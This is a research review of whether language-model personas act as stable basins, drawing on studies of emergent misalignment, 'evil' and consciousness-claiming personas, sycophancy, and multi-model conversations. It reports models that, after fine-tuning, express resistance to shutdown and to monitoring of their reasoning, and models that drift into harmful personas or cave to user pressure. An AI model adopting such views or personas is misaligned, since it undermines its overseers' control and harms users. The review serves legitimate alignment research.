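A steady push of 0.1 moves the assistant's state only from −1 to about −0.88, and the state returns to −1 when the push ends. It also returns to −1 after any other steady push below about 0.19. A push of 0.25 carries the state across, but it takes ten turns to get past 0, and if the user stops sooner, the state slides back. Once across, it settles at 1 when the push ends, and only a push of more than about 0.19 in the opposite direction will bring it back. Because of this hysteresis, the state can rest at either −0.88 or 1.09 under the same push of 0.1, depending on where it started.

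Now take a simpler system, in which 0 is the assistant:

*x*(*t*+1) = 0.5*x* + *u*

A steady push of 0.1 moves the state to 0.2. When the push ends, the state's distance from 0 halves every turn until it is back at 0. A push ten times as large moves the state to 2, and it still returns to 0 when the push ends. The system's default, 0, is its only stable state.

The mixing desk from the background section is even simpler, with *x*(*t*+1) = *x* + *u*. Nothing pulls the state anywhere, so it stays where the last push left it.

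| | Two resting points | One resting point | Mixing desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different starts converge | Yes, on 1 or −1 | Yes, on 0 | No |
| Small pushes fade | Yes | Yes | No |
| Barrier | Yes, at 0 | No | No |
| Route affects the final state | Yes | No | Yes |

A persona that persists after a push is weak evidence for a basin, because a continuous trait could also stay where it was pushed, like a slider on a mixing desk. Only a system with at least two resting points both recovers from a small push and remains changed after a large one.

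A slow response can also look like hysteresis. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave an agent a numerical mood and measured the area between its path as the mood fell and its path as it recovered. The area was zero for an agent with no stored mood, 4.36 for one whose mood persisted from turn to turn, and 21.19 for one whose mood had a lot of inertia. The one-resting-point system would also trace different paths out and back if the push changed quickly, so researchers have to hold the push steady and let the model settle before they compare the paths.

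### Beckmann and Butlin's three hypotheses

Beckmann and Butlin make the most developed case for separate basins. They ask which part of a language model, if any, could count as a mind. A persona is one candidate because it has fairly consistent values and traits. But if personas blend into one another, any boundary between one mind and the next is arbitrary.

The first of their three hypotheses is that single directions act as gateways to broad patterns of behaviour. They argue that training on insecure code can't plausibly teach a model sinister views on unrelated subjects such as medicine and politics, so the network must already contain the means to produce such views, and a shift along one direction makes them accessible. They add that steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as one would expect if the direction acts as an early switch.

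The second hypothesis is that these directions together form a persona space with few dimensions. The third is that this space contains separate regions, or basins of attraction, each corresponding to a coherent persona. A region counts as a basin to the extent that it is "privileged", meaning the model tends to converge on it, and "sticky", meaning the model is hard to move out of it. The region must also affect behaviour broadly and coherently.

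Each of the three toy systems has a direction along which character varies, so the first two hypotheses could be true in all of them. The case for basins therefore depends on the third hypothesis. "Privileged" corresponds to convergence, and "sticky" covers recovery and the barrier. The definition doesn't mention hysteresis, although natural boundaries between sticky regions would normally produce it.

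Beckmann and Butlin describe the evidence for their third hypothesis as partial. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper on how people recognise an AI's character, points out that both of their persona-based accounts of minds need regions that are discrete and stable enough. Beckmann and Butlin, however, think one of these accounts, on which a new mind begins when the persona changes within a conversation, might work with some other boundary.

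### Shallow roles and deeper personas

If every role had its own basin, Lu and colleagues' list of roles alone would imply 275 basins. Beckmann and Butlin avoid this by treating most roles as shallow performances on top of a few deeper personas. They say the assistant can play Voldemort and still refuse harmful requests, while a more deeply induced Voldemort does not refuse.

Their main evidence comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which used 15 historical characters, such as Darwin, who would have believed things now known to be false. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones in a model's activations, and scaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They then measured how far each character's false beliefs moved towards 1 when the model took on that character.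 They also challenged the model's false claims and checked whether it relied on them in later reasoning.

Prompts and examples in the context changed the models' outputs but barely changed what the models represented as true. The table shows the results for three kinds of fine-tuning in Llama 3.3 70B. Open Character Training, the second kind, trains a model on a written description of a character's outlook and then on the character's reflections on itself.

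| Fine-tuning | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful data | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model trained on Darwin's answers claimed that light travels through the ether. When a user questioned this, the model replied in character that it was no physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty. A model trained on harmful data was more likely to repeat its claim when questioned.

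This is good evidence that two models can play a character equally well but differ in how much they have changed internally. The comparison is uneven, though, because the harmful models were tested on different statements, and the 0.28 comes from claims about historical atrocities, which shifted the most. The probe may also track how plausible a statement sounds in context rather than whether the model treats it as true.

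Sturgeon and colleagues call emergent misalignment different in kind from role-play, but they also describe their results as a spectrum, with Open Character Training in the middle. That intermediate result counts against a sharp division between roles and personas. It doesn't rule out basins, since each kind of training changes the network and could create a basin of a different depth.

Depth also varies with the model. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues separately scored how firmly a model holds an assigned identity and how far its behaviour moves towards harm. They gave GPT-4.1 the identity of Voldemort in several ways, and each version introduced itself as Voldemort. When they asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made with examples in the context refused, while the version made with a two-sentence system prompt gave advice. The system prompt produced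 at least as firm an identity as fine-tuning did. With system prompts, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 for identity and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35.

A prompt doesn't always produce a shallow role, at least in behaviour. But even a character with a firm identity can keep some of the assistant's habits. *The Assistant in Disguise* describes features that make role-played characters comfort the user or repeatedly ask whether they can help, while keeping their identities.

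The number of available characters may differ between models too. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that GLM has a second character, with Claude's style, which appears when a prompt calls the model Claude. The same prompt doesn't change Kimi's style or behaviour. But a character that appears when someone names it need not have a basin, because the name keeps pushing the model toward that character for as long as it stays in the prompt.

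### The assistant as a basin

Beckmann and Butlin are most confident about the assistant persona. Developers design post-training to concentrate a model's behaviour around it, and models depart from it only when a conversation pushes them to.

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) offers better evidence that models converge on the assistant than the fact that every new chat starts with it. Models with an assigned persona at first complied with more harmful requests than the same models without one. As the conversations went on, they refused more of these requests and moved towards the behaviour of models with no persona. But they also refused more harmless requests than those models from the start, and this over-caution increased in conversations centred on the persona. Some of the change may therefore be a general increase in caution rather than a return to the default.

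Nobody has run a clean test of recovery, since practical requests such as coding may themselves push a model towards the assistant.

A model that leaves its persona only under pressure doesn't necessarily have a barrier, because all three toy systems also move only when pushed. If there is a barrier, mild pressure should have a small, temporary effect however long it is applied, and slightly stronger pressure should eventually have a large, lasting one. Researchers could repeat one conversation with the same user at several levels of insistence and look for a level at which the final outcomes split into two groups.

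The evidence for hysteresis is mixed. The user's latest message predicts much of a model's position on the Assistant Axis, but Beckmann and Butlin's cache editing shows that the model's earlier replies also matter. A system with one resting point and some memory could produce both results.

The assistant is thus a plausible resting point, and the system with one resting point explains the evidence at least as well as the system with two. If there is only one, the assistant's basin includes every state the model can reach, so it has no edge that could separate one persona from another.

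### Aura, the persona that claims to be conscious

The philosopher David Chalmers gets emails from people who believe their conversations with a chatbot have brought out a conscious being, which he suggests calling Aura. Beckmann and Butlin identify Aura with the "ghost in the machine", the character that Qwen 3 32B adopts when a user presses it about its own experience.

Many users arrive at a similar character, which is some evidence of convergence. But people who write to a philosopher of consciousness are not a random sample, and they may well have asked their chatbots similar questions. In any of the toy systems, similar pushes would lead to similar places.

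Beckmann and Butlin also observe that Qwen's activations stay within a range while it speaks as Aura, and they take this as a reason to think of Aura as a region rather than a point. But some fluctuation is inevitable because each token has different content, so a range doesn't imply a boundary. They describe the model's movement away from the assistant as steady, whereas a constant push in the toy system with two resting points produces slow movement up to the barrier and rapid movement after it. But the user's questions became more pointed as the conversation went on, so the push may not have been constant, and the shape of the curve can't show whether there was a barrier.

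They call Aura sticky because leaving it takes active pressure. The conversation shows only how the model entered Aura. Their cache edit brought the assistant back, but the edit was itself a strong push, and nobody checked whether the model would have returned without one.

There is better evidence that Aura's traits belong together. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 short examples in which it claims to be conscious and to have feelings while still identifying as an AI. They tested 20 preferences that the examples didn't mention. The fine-tuned model expressed more negative views of being shut down and of having its reasoning monitored, and more desire for autonomy. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted in the same directions, but less.

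These opinions may cluster because each is a natural one for a conscious being to hold, in which case no basin is needed to explain them. GPT-4.1 also shifted much further when instructed in a system prompt to act as if it were conscious than it did after fine-tuning, so role-play alone can produce the pattern.

Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 are stronger evidence against a separate Aura basin. They had similar preferences without any special training or prompt, and they said they were unsure whether they were conscious. Much of Aura's profile is therefore part of the default assistant in those models. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also stayed helpful and mostly well behaved. Aura might therefore be the same assistant with a different view of its own nature, rather than a second persona separated from it by a barrier.

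A related character called Spiral, first seen in GPT-4o, held its identity firmly in *Personascope*, scoring 0.81, yet it refused all 40 harmful requests. This doesn't show that it shares all of the assistant's values, because the tests mostly measure harm and would miss a new wish for privacy or autonomy.

### The "evil" persona

The "evil" persona has the best evidence of convergence, because training on different kinds of bad advice can shift models in similar directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) shows that a model can learn to give bad advice in just one area, but only if training includes an extra penalty. General misalignment fits the training data better than the narrow kind and holds up better when the researchers disturb it.

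Examples given in a conversation also evoke some characters more easily than others. Berczi and colleagues made Llama 3.3 70B identify as Hitler with a few biographical facts, but up to 90 examples involving old German city names, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no change in persona. They infer that the pre-training text must already contain a coherent character for the examples to evoke. Beckmann and Butlin also cite a 2025 paper in which Afonin and colleagues produced broad misalignment with narrow examples in the prompt.

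All this makes the evil persona easy to reach, which is most of what "privileged" means. But villains are common in the pre-training text, and models can all move toward the same persona even if it isn't in a basin, like the marbles rolling the same way on a tilted table.

Only 12.6% of answers were misaligned in Sturgeon and colleagues' Qwen 2.5 14B, 10% in their Qwen 3 8B and 6% in their Llama 3.3 70B. If harmful fine-tuning had moved these models into an evil basin, one might also expect them to act evil most of the time. A defender of basins could reply that training instead enlarges the evil basin, so that a few more answers fall into it. This is testable, because a model should then be much more likely to give an evil answer after an evil one than after a normal one.

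One result suggests that the same steering affects different personas differently. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) steered a model along a direction that tracks how much the current persona likes a task. With an evil persona prompt, steering raised a judge's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.14 to 4.9 on a scale that starts at 1. With the assistant persona, the rating stayed at about 1 at every steering strength.

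This could mean that steering never pushed the assistant over a barrier. The researchers give a simpler explanation, that the direction amplifies whichever persona is active. The two conditions also had different prompts throughout, so they differed in more than the model's starting state. And steering in the opposite direction moved the evil persona back towards the assistant's voice.

The misaligned models also may not share one coherent persona. Vetter and colleagues found several forms of misalignment, and Costa and Vicente argue that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters separate. A model damaged in this way might behave badly without having settled into any basin.

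### Getting back from a harmful persona

As evidence for a sticky evil persona, Beckmann and Butlin cite Berczi and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which was harder to realign after five passes through the training data than after two. Even this result can be explained without a barrier. The model identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes and 99% after five, or 0.9 and 4.6 in the log-odds that Bigelow and colleagues use. If the AI answers subtracted 3 from both, the rates would fall to 11% and 83%. The same push would lower the second rate much less only because it started at higher log-odds. The researchers measured recovery by alignment instead of identity, so this is an illustration and not a fit to the data.

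The closest test of return within a conversation concerns wrong answers, not personas. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested seven open-weight models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on two sets of 500 multiple-choice questions. A simulated user insisted on a particular wrong answer with growing force, then asked the model to ignore this and answer from factual knowledge. Shnaidman then compared the wrong answer's probability with its probability in a fresh conversation, and calls the difference sycophancy hysteresis.

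For Mistral-7B on the harder set of questions, the probability rose from 9% to 92% under pressure and fell only to 75% after the reset. For Qwen2.5-7B on the easier set, it rose from 10% to 93% and fell back to 11%. Asking for a reset restored normal behaviour in two of the 14 combinations of model and question set, as did having the user admit the mistake. Deleting the messages that applied the pressure restored it in all 14.

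The push hadn't ended when this result was measured, because the user's earlier messages were still in the context and the model processed them again for every answer. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that the state would stay across the barrier after the push ends, as it would in the two-resting-point system. Deleting the messages in stages reduced the effect gradually. In the five combinations with the most persistent effects, the average gap was 0.46 with the full history, 0.41 without the most forceful message, 0.28 without the two most forceful, and almost zero without any of them.

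The complete recovery after the messages are deleted doesn't count against basins either. A model's state comes from the transcript, so deleting the messages removes the state along with the push. Any model would then behave much as it does in a fresh conversation, however deep its basins were.

Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of the user's messages, which push the model, from the effect of the model's own replies, which carry its state forward. A conversational basin would form if a model kept following the character of its earlier replies. Shnaidman notes that the experiment couldn't separate the two effects, because the history contained both the user's insistence and the model's answers. Researchers could keep the user's messages and replace a harmful persona's replies with the assistant's, or do the reverse. If the persona changes to match the replies, the model's own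 text is sustaining it.

To test for hysteresis, researchers could add biographical facts to a conversation until the model adopts the harmful persona, then add ordinary AI answers until it switches back. If evidence adds up, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the model should switch back at the same balance of evidence as it first switched. If recent text counts for more, it should switch back sooner. If a barrier separates the two personas, it should switch back later. A late return would be strong evidence for a second basin, because neither of the other explanations predicts it.

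## Direct measurements of basins in activations and in model conversations

Some researchers use tests of recovery and hysteresis to infer basins from a model's behavior. Others have tried to observe basins directly, either in the layers that process a single token or in the states where long conversations end up. They have found good evidence that language models contain basins of some kind, but much less evidence that any of these basins corresponds to a persona.

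### Sweeping a circle through activation space

A model usually keeps writing coherent text after a large steering vector is added to an activation, even though this should give the later layers an input unlike any in training. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the layers move unusual activations back towards ordinary ones. They looked for this effect in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

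Their probe starts with an activation *x* at one layer and a direction *u* of length 1 at right angles to it. They replace *x* with other points on a circle around the origin:

point at angle θ = *x* cos θ + |*x*| *u* sin θ

Every point on the circle has the same length as *x*. The point at 0° is *x* itself, and the point at 90° lies along *u*. Each point is passed through the next few layers, and the speed is how far the output moves for each small step in angle. Compared with the rest of the circle, the layers squeeze neighbouring points together where the speed is low and spread them apart where it is high.

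Suppose a second activation lies at 90° on the circle. If the layers turn inputs at 0°, 10° and 20° into outputs at 0°, 2° and 5°, an activation pushed 10° off course ends up only 2° off. The output then has to change faster somewhere else, perhaps from 20° to 70° as the input goes from 40° to 50°. Finlayson and colleagues call the regions where the output changes slowly basins, and the region between them where it changes quickly a barrier.

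They drew circles through pairs of natural activations, taken from random positions in web pages and other documents, and found a barrier between the two activations in a pair. They also made synthetic activations that matched some statistics of the natural ones, such as mean and variance. Pairs of synthetic activations generally shared a basin.

Barrier height alone was enough to distinguish natural pairs from synthetic ones, with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996 across three models. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair, so guessing would give 0.5.

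This is a strong result about natural and synthetic activations, but not about character. The natural pairs came from random documents, so almost any two tokens seem to have a barrier between them. A barrier between a token from a pirate persona and one from the assistant would mean little unless it was higher than the barriers between the assistant's own tokens.

A low speed also doesn't prove that activations return to where they were, because it is low only relative to the rest of the circle. A small error could still grow inside one of these basins, but more slowly than elsewhere. Changes in activation length are better evidence of correction. Natural activations grow moderately as they pass through the layers, while synthetic ones often shrink at first and then approach the natural growth rate. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the layers move synthetic activations into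 more natural regions.

All of this happens while the model processes one token. In some experiments, the researchers removed the preceding text, which would otherwise carry a persona from one turn to the next.

### Basins for refusal and for languages

Finlayson and colleagues also used the probe along directions with a known meaning. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they computed a refusal direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests and mapped the space around each token of a few replies. When the model explained why the sky is blue, its tokens lay in one basin, and many had a second, shallower basin on the refusal side. When it refused to explain how to poison someone, its tokens lay in the refusal basin, often with a shallow one on the other side.

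The researchers then asked about the sky again and pushed only the first token of the reply into the refusal basin. The model refused, and most of its later tokens also fell in the refusal basin.

A test for persona basins needs to push the activations and then stop pushing. This comes close, but the words already written could have kept the refusal going. The maps also come from only a few examples. If answering and refusing are separate basins, they are both within a single persona, because the assistant stays in character either way. Basins in activation space therefore need not correspond to characters.

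The test with languages was much larger. In a Llama 3.1 model, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text fell into three separate basins, and the English basin was the largest. The researchers predicted that steering from English to Chinese would work best if each push moved the activation to the slowest point of the neighbouring basin, so they set the strength separately for each activation. The table shows the results for 10,000 tokens of English web text. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, could belong to either language.

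| Steering strength | Next token Chinese | Next token not Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia text | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Set by the basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best for each token, chosen with hindsight | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Using the basins beat a well-tuned fixed push by about three percentage points. This supports the idea that the basins affect what the model writes, but any method that adjusts the push for each activation might beat a fixed one, because some activations start closer to Chinese than others. Comparing the basin method with one that adjusts the push without using the basins would show how much the basins contribute.

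Finlayson and colleagues did not try the probe on a trait vector or on the Assistant Axis, so nobody yet knows whether either crosses a barrier of this kind.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) extends the idea from one token to a whole answer. It describes two basins, one for correct answers and one for hallucinated answers. Disturbing a correct answer at a single step turned it into a hallucinated one 87.5% of the time, and it mattered little which step was disturbed. Correcting a hallucinated answer was much harder. If personas had basins like these, the assistant could be easy to push out of its basin and hard to bring back. But the paper counts each newly written token as part of the system's state, so the false text the model has already written may be largely what keeps it hallucinating.

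### Where conversations between models end up

Ko and Geiping looked for basins over a much longer stretch of text in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. Two copies of the same model debated topics such as school uniforms and the death penalty for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. Ko and Geiping turned each message into a text embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. They compared the final messages of eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 and GPT-4o mini.

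The conversations started in the same region and moved apart, with each model tending towards its own area. The same pattern appeared when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", so the debate roles alone don't explain it. Repeating some of the debates with three random seeds led to similar endpoints, so the areas aren't just the result of chance in a single run.

To measure how distinct the areas are, Ko and Geiping calculated a basin separation score for each model:

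score = (mean squared distance from the model's endpoints to the nearest rival's) / (mean squared distance from the model's endpoints to their own centre)

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but this formula can't give a score below 1. Suppose two models both have endpoints at −1 and 1 on a line. The mean squared distance from the centre is 1. The squared distances between the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. Two identical sets of endpoints therefore score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

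A low score doesn't prove overlap either, because a tight group close to a loose one gives a low score even if the two are separate. For all four of those models, the nearest other model was Gemini Flash, whose endpoints are tightly packed. The silhouette score, which is easier to interpret, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to any other. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.066 and grouping them by topic gave −0.032, so the models differ only slightly.

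Conversations in a basin should also converge from different starting points. But in five of the eight models, conversations on different topics were further apart at the end than at the first turn.

A larger problem is that these areas separate one model from another. If a single model had two persona basins, its own endpoints should fall into two groups. Ko and Geiping cite a 2026 study by Bricknell that comes closer to testing this. It found distinct clusters of end states in DeepSeek-V3, and the opening conversation predicted which cluster the model reached. The clusters could be a sign of several basins, but the opening stays in the context and may keep pushing the model towards the same end state.

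### How models pull on each other

Ko and Geiping also paired different models with each other. They measured how far each model moved from its usual endpoint towards its partner's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means reaching the partner's endpoint. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27 on average, and its partners started commenting on the conversation itself, as it does. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but it appears in only one of the 17 pairs.

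For every model, at least 98% of the endpoints lay between 0 and 1. If one model had tipped its partner into another basin, we might expect the endpoints to cluster near 0 or 1. Intermediate endpoints fit better with a resting point that shifts under a steady push. But the partner kept pushing throughout, so we can't tell from the debates whether a model would have gone back to its usual endpoint once the pushing stopped.

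Text embeddings also measure character poorly. They reflect the content and style of a message, so the embeddings of a model's messages will shift when it reuses its partner's phrases, even if its values stay the same.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

The best-known end state was reported in a single model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' safety and behaviour, describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 given instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most of the conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, sometimes with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages standing for silence. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.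 Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it did not train the model to behave this way.

Two copies of a model with nothing to do will naturally turn to the subject they share, so similar endings to their conversations are less surprising than they look. Anthropic's better evidence comes from automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of those conversations also reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one, the model began by planning a covert criminal network and ended with Buddhist-sounding verse. Anthropic observed no other comparable state.

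This is good evidence that conversations from different starting points can converge. But in the other 87% of the tests the model did not reach the state within 50 turns. When the two copies in the open-ended conversations could end the exchange, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual part began.

The system card doesn't report any attempt to push the model out of the bliss state, so it doesn't show whether the model would have returned to it. Each copy was also replying to another copy in the same state. If each reply slightly exaggerates the last, the conversation can escalate even if neither copy would stay in that state with an ordinary user. A simple test would be to interrupt the pair with a few turns of unrelated work, then replace one copy with a person who writes plainly.

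The bliss state resembles Aura, the character that claims to be conscious, but it may not be a second persona. The copies stayed warm and cooperative, so this could be the usual assistant with some traits made much stronger. Measuring activations could help settle this, but Anthropic reports only the text.

### Clusters in what models read

Other researchers have looked for groups among activations without following them over time. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 14 personas, each defined by a personality, ethical view or political view. They gave the models statements that someone with each persona would agree or disagree with, and recorded the activation at the last token of each statement. In the later layers, activations for statements the persona would agree with separated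 clearly from activations for statements it would disagree with. For the five personality traits in Llama 3 8B Instruct, silhouette scores in the last layer were around 0.8.

Part of that gap exists because Cintas and colleagues excluded ambiguous statements, whose labels had a confidence below 0.85.

They also report that political views occupy "more distinct regions" than ethical ones, where a region is a set of entries in the activation, not a cluster of points. Between 2.1% and 5.5% of the entries were specific to a single political view, compared with 0.4% to 1.4% for a single ethical theory. But the largest overlap in the political group was between conservative and liberal statements. Individual entries are also a questionable unit because of the rotations that Elhage and colleagues describe, and the models were reading about these views rather than adopting them.

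In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a description of an AI agent's whole character, seven paraphrases of it and seven documents about other agents. When averaged over all the tokens in each document, the activations for the paraphrases were much closer to each other than to those for the other agents. The result held in Gemma 2 9B. Vasilenko calls this a geometric claim, not a dynamical one, because the experiment did not show activations moving towards a cluster. Paraphrases of other kinds of text, such as a recipe, might well cluster too. In Llama, the effect also disappeared when Vasilenko used only the last token instead of the average.

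In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) describe clusters of neuron activity that represent situations. They prompted Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B to show different personality traits while answering questions on 30 topics, and recorded which neurons became active. The activity patterns for two topics within one trait could be as far apart as those for two different traits.

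Wei and colleagues then plotted four topics within one trait and saw a cluster for each topic, with some overlap, which they take as a sign of a continuous space. The clusters aren't conclusive, because the plot was made with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the directions that best separate the groups and so tends to produce clusters. The overlap isn't conclusive either, since two groups can overlap on a flat plot and still be separate in the full space. The finding about topics is more useful here, because it means a search for persona clusters could easily find topics instead. Researchers should therefore compare characters answering the same question.

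### After the push ends

A few experiments have disturbed a model and then let it run on its own. The most systematic is Kaplanski's *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, which fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps, inserted text along the way and checked which cluster of end states each run reached. About 40 inserted tokens were enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster from a matched run without inserted text. But random sampling alone caused two matched runs without inserted text to end in different clusters about 35% of the time.

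Far fewer runs left their original cluster straight after the insertion and were still outside it at the end. With 400 inserted tokens, this happened in about 36% of runs when the model could see only the last 12,000 characters. When the model could see everything, it happened in about half, and with 1,500 tokens in 75% to 80%. A lasting change can therefore depend on the inserted text remaining visible, in which case the text is still influencing the model. The clusters are also groups of similar texts, not personas.

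*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* reports a release test with an actual persona. Fraile Navarro reproduced the incident with the agent "Paul" in Claude Opus 4.5 by removing the system prompt that described Paul but keeping the conversation. The agent never treated Paul as someone else in 20 sessions where a person had just talked with Paul at some length. It did so in eight out of ten sessions where the previous turn was a single automated status check, and running 15 checks instead of one didn't make this more likely. Restoring the prompt brought Paul back every time.

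The agent software's long system prompt was still in place and may have contributed to the model's apparent recovery, when it returned to the default after a routine status check. The behaviour could also be misleading, because in another version the agent seemed normal when the user greeted it without using Paul's name, yet all ten agents said they were Claude when asked.

A model's earlier personality may also affect how strongly it takes on a new one. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) instructed models that handle both images and text to change personality in the middle of a conversation. The new trait usually appeared, but more weakly than in a fresh conversation. For example, models told to be low in openness scored 1.0 on a personality questionnaire when they had that instruction from the start, and 2.3 when they switched to it partway through. A lasting basin could cause this, but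 so could the old instruction, which was still in the context.

### A decisive test along the Assistant Axis

None of these experiments pushes a model along a direction that represents character and then runs it for a long period without the push. The tools for such an experiment already exist. Lu and colleagues can measure a model's position on the Assistant Axis at every turn, and Finlayson and colleagues' probe can be used to look for barriers along that axis.

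The sweep should come first because it takes little compute. Researchers would run a model such as Qwen 3 32B on the same answer twice, once with a prompt describing the default assistant and once with a prompt describing a ghost. They would take the activations for the same token in both runs, draw a circle through them and measure the barrier between them. They would then repeat this with two differently worded assistant prompts. Almost any two natural activations have a barrier between them, so researchers would need to check whether the barrier is higher between characters than within one character, for pairs separated by the same angle.

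A high barrier would show that the layers keep the two characters separate while processing a token. To test whether a conversation stays with one character, researchers would steer the model away from the assistant for about five turns, stop steering, and continue for another fifteen, repeating this at many strengths. Suppose the assistant normally reads 10 on the axis, the ghost reads 2, and any barrier lies at 5. Steering at three increasing strengths leaves the model at 8, 6 and 4. The table shows where it should be fifteen turns later.

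| | Pushed to 8 | Pushed to 6 | Pushed to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate basins for assistant and ghost | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| One basin, around the assistant | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Continuous, with no pull | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The hardest part is choosing the user's messages after the push, because they also move the model. Researchers could use Lu and colleagues' regression to pick messages with predicted positions near the middle. They should send the same messages in conversations without a push and in those that began with the ghost. Pushing the ghost back towards the assistant in small steps would test for hysteresis.

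Researchers would also need to find out what sustains a changed persona. In one version of the experiment, the conversation would continue as it was. In a second, they would rebuild the key-value cache from the transcript, which removes every trace of the steering except the words the model wrote. In a third, they would replace those words with ordinary assistant replies but shift the stored keys and values towards the ghost persona, the reverse of what Beckmann and Butlin did. If the ghost persists only in the first two versions, its own words are sustaining it, so any basin is a property of the conversation and not of the activations alone.

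Kaplanski's 35% figure shows why researchers should compare each pushed conversation with several copies without the push. Some runs should also push the activations by the same distance in a random direction. Researchers should plot every conversation separately, because an average of 6 could mean that all the runs stopped at 6 or that half went to 10 and half to 2. They should also ask "who are you?" in copies of the conversation that they then discard. A model can sound normal without having recovered its persona, and its activations can return to normal along one axis while still differing in other directions.

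Even a clear result would apply only to the characters and model tested. To look for an evil basin, researchers would have to repeat the experiment along a direction for evil.
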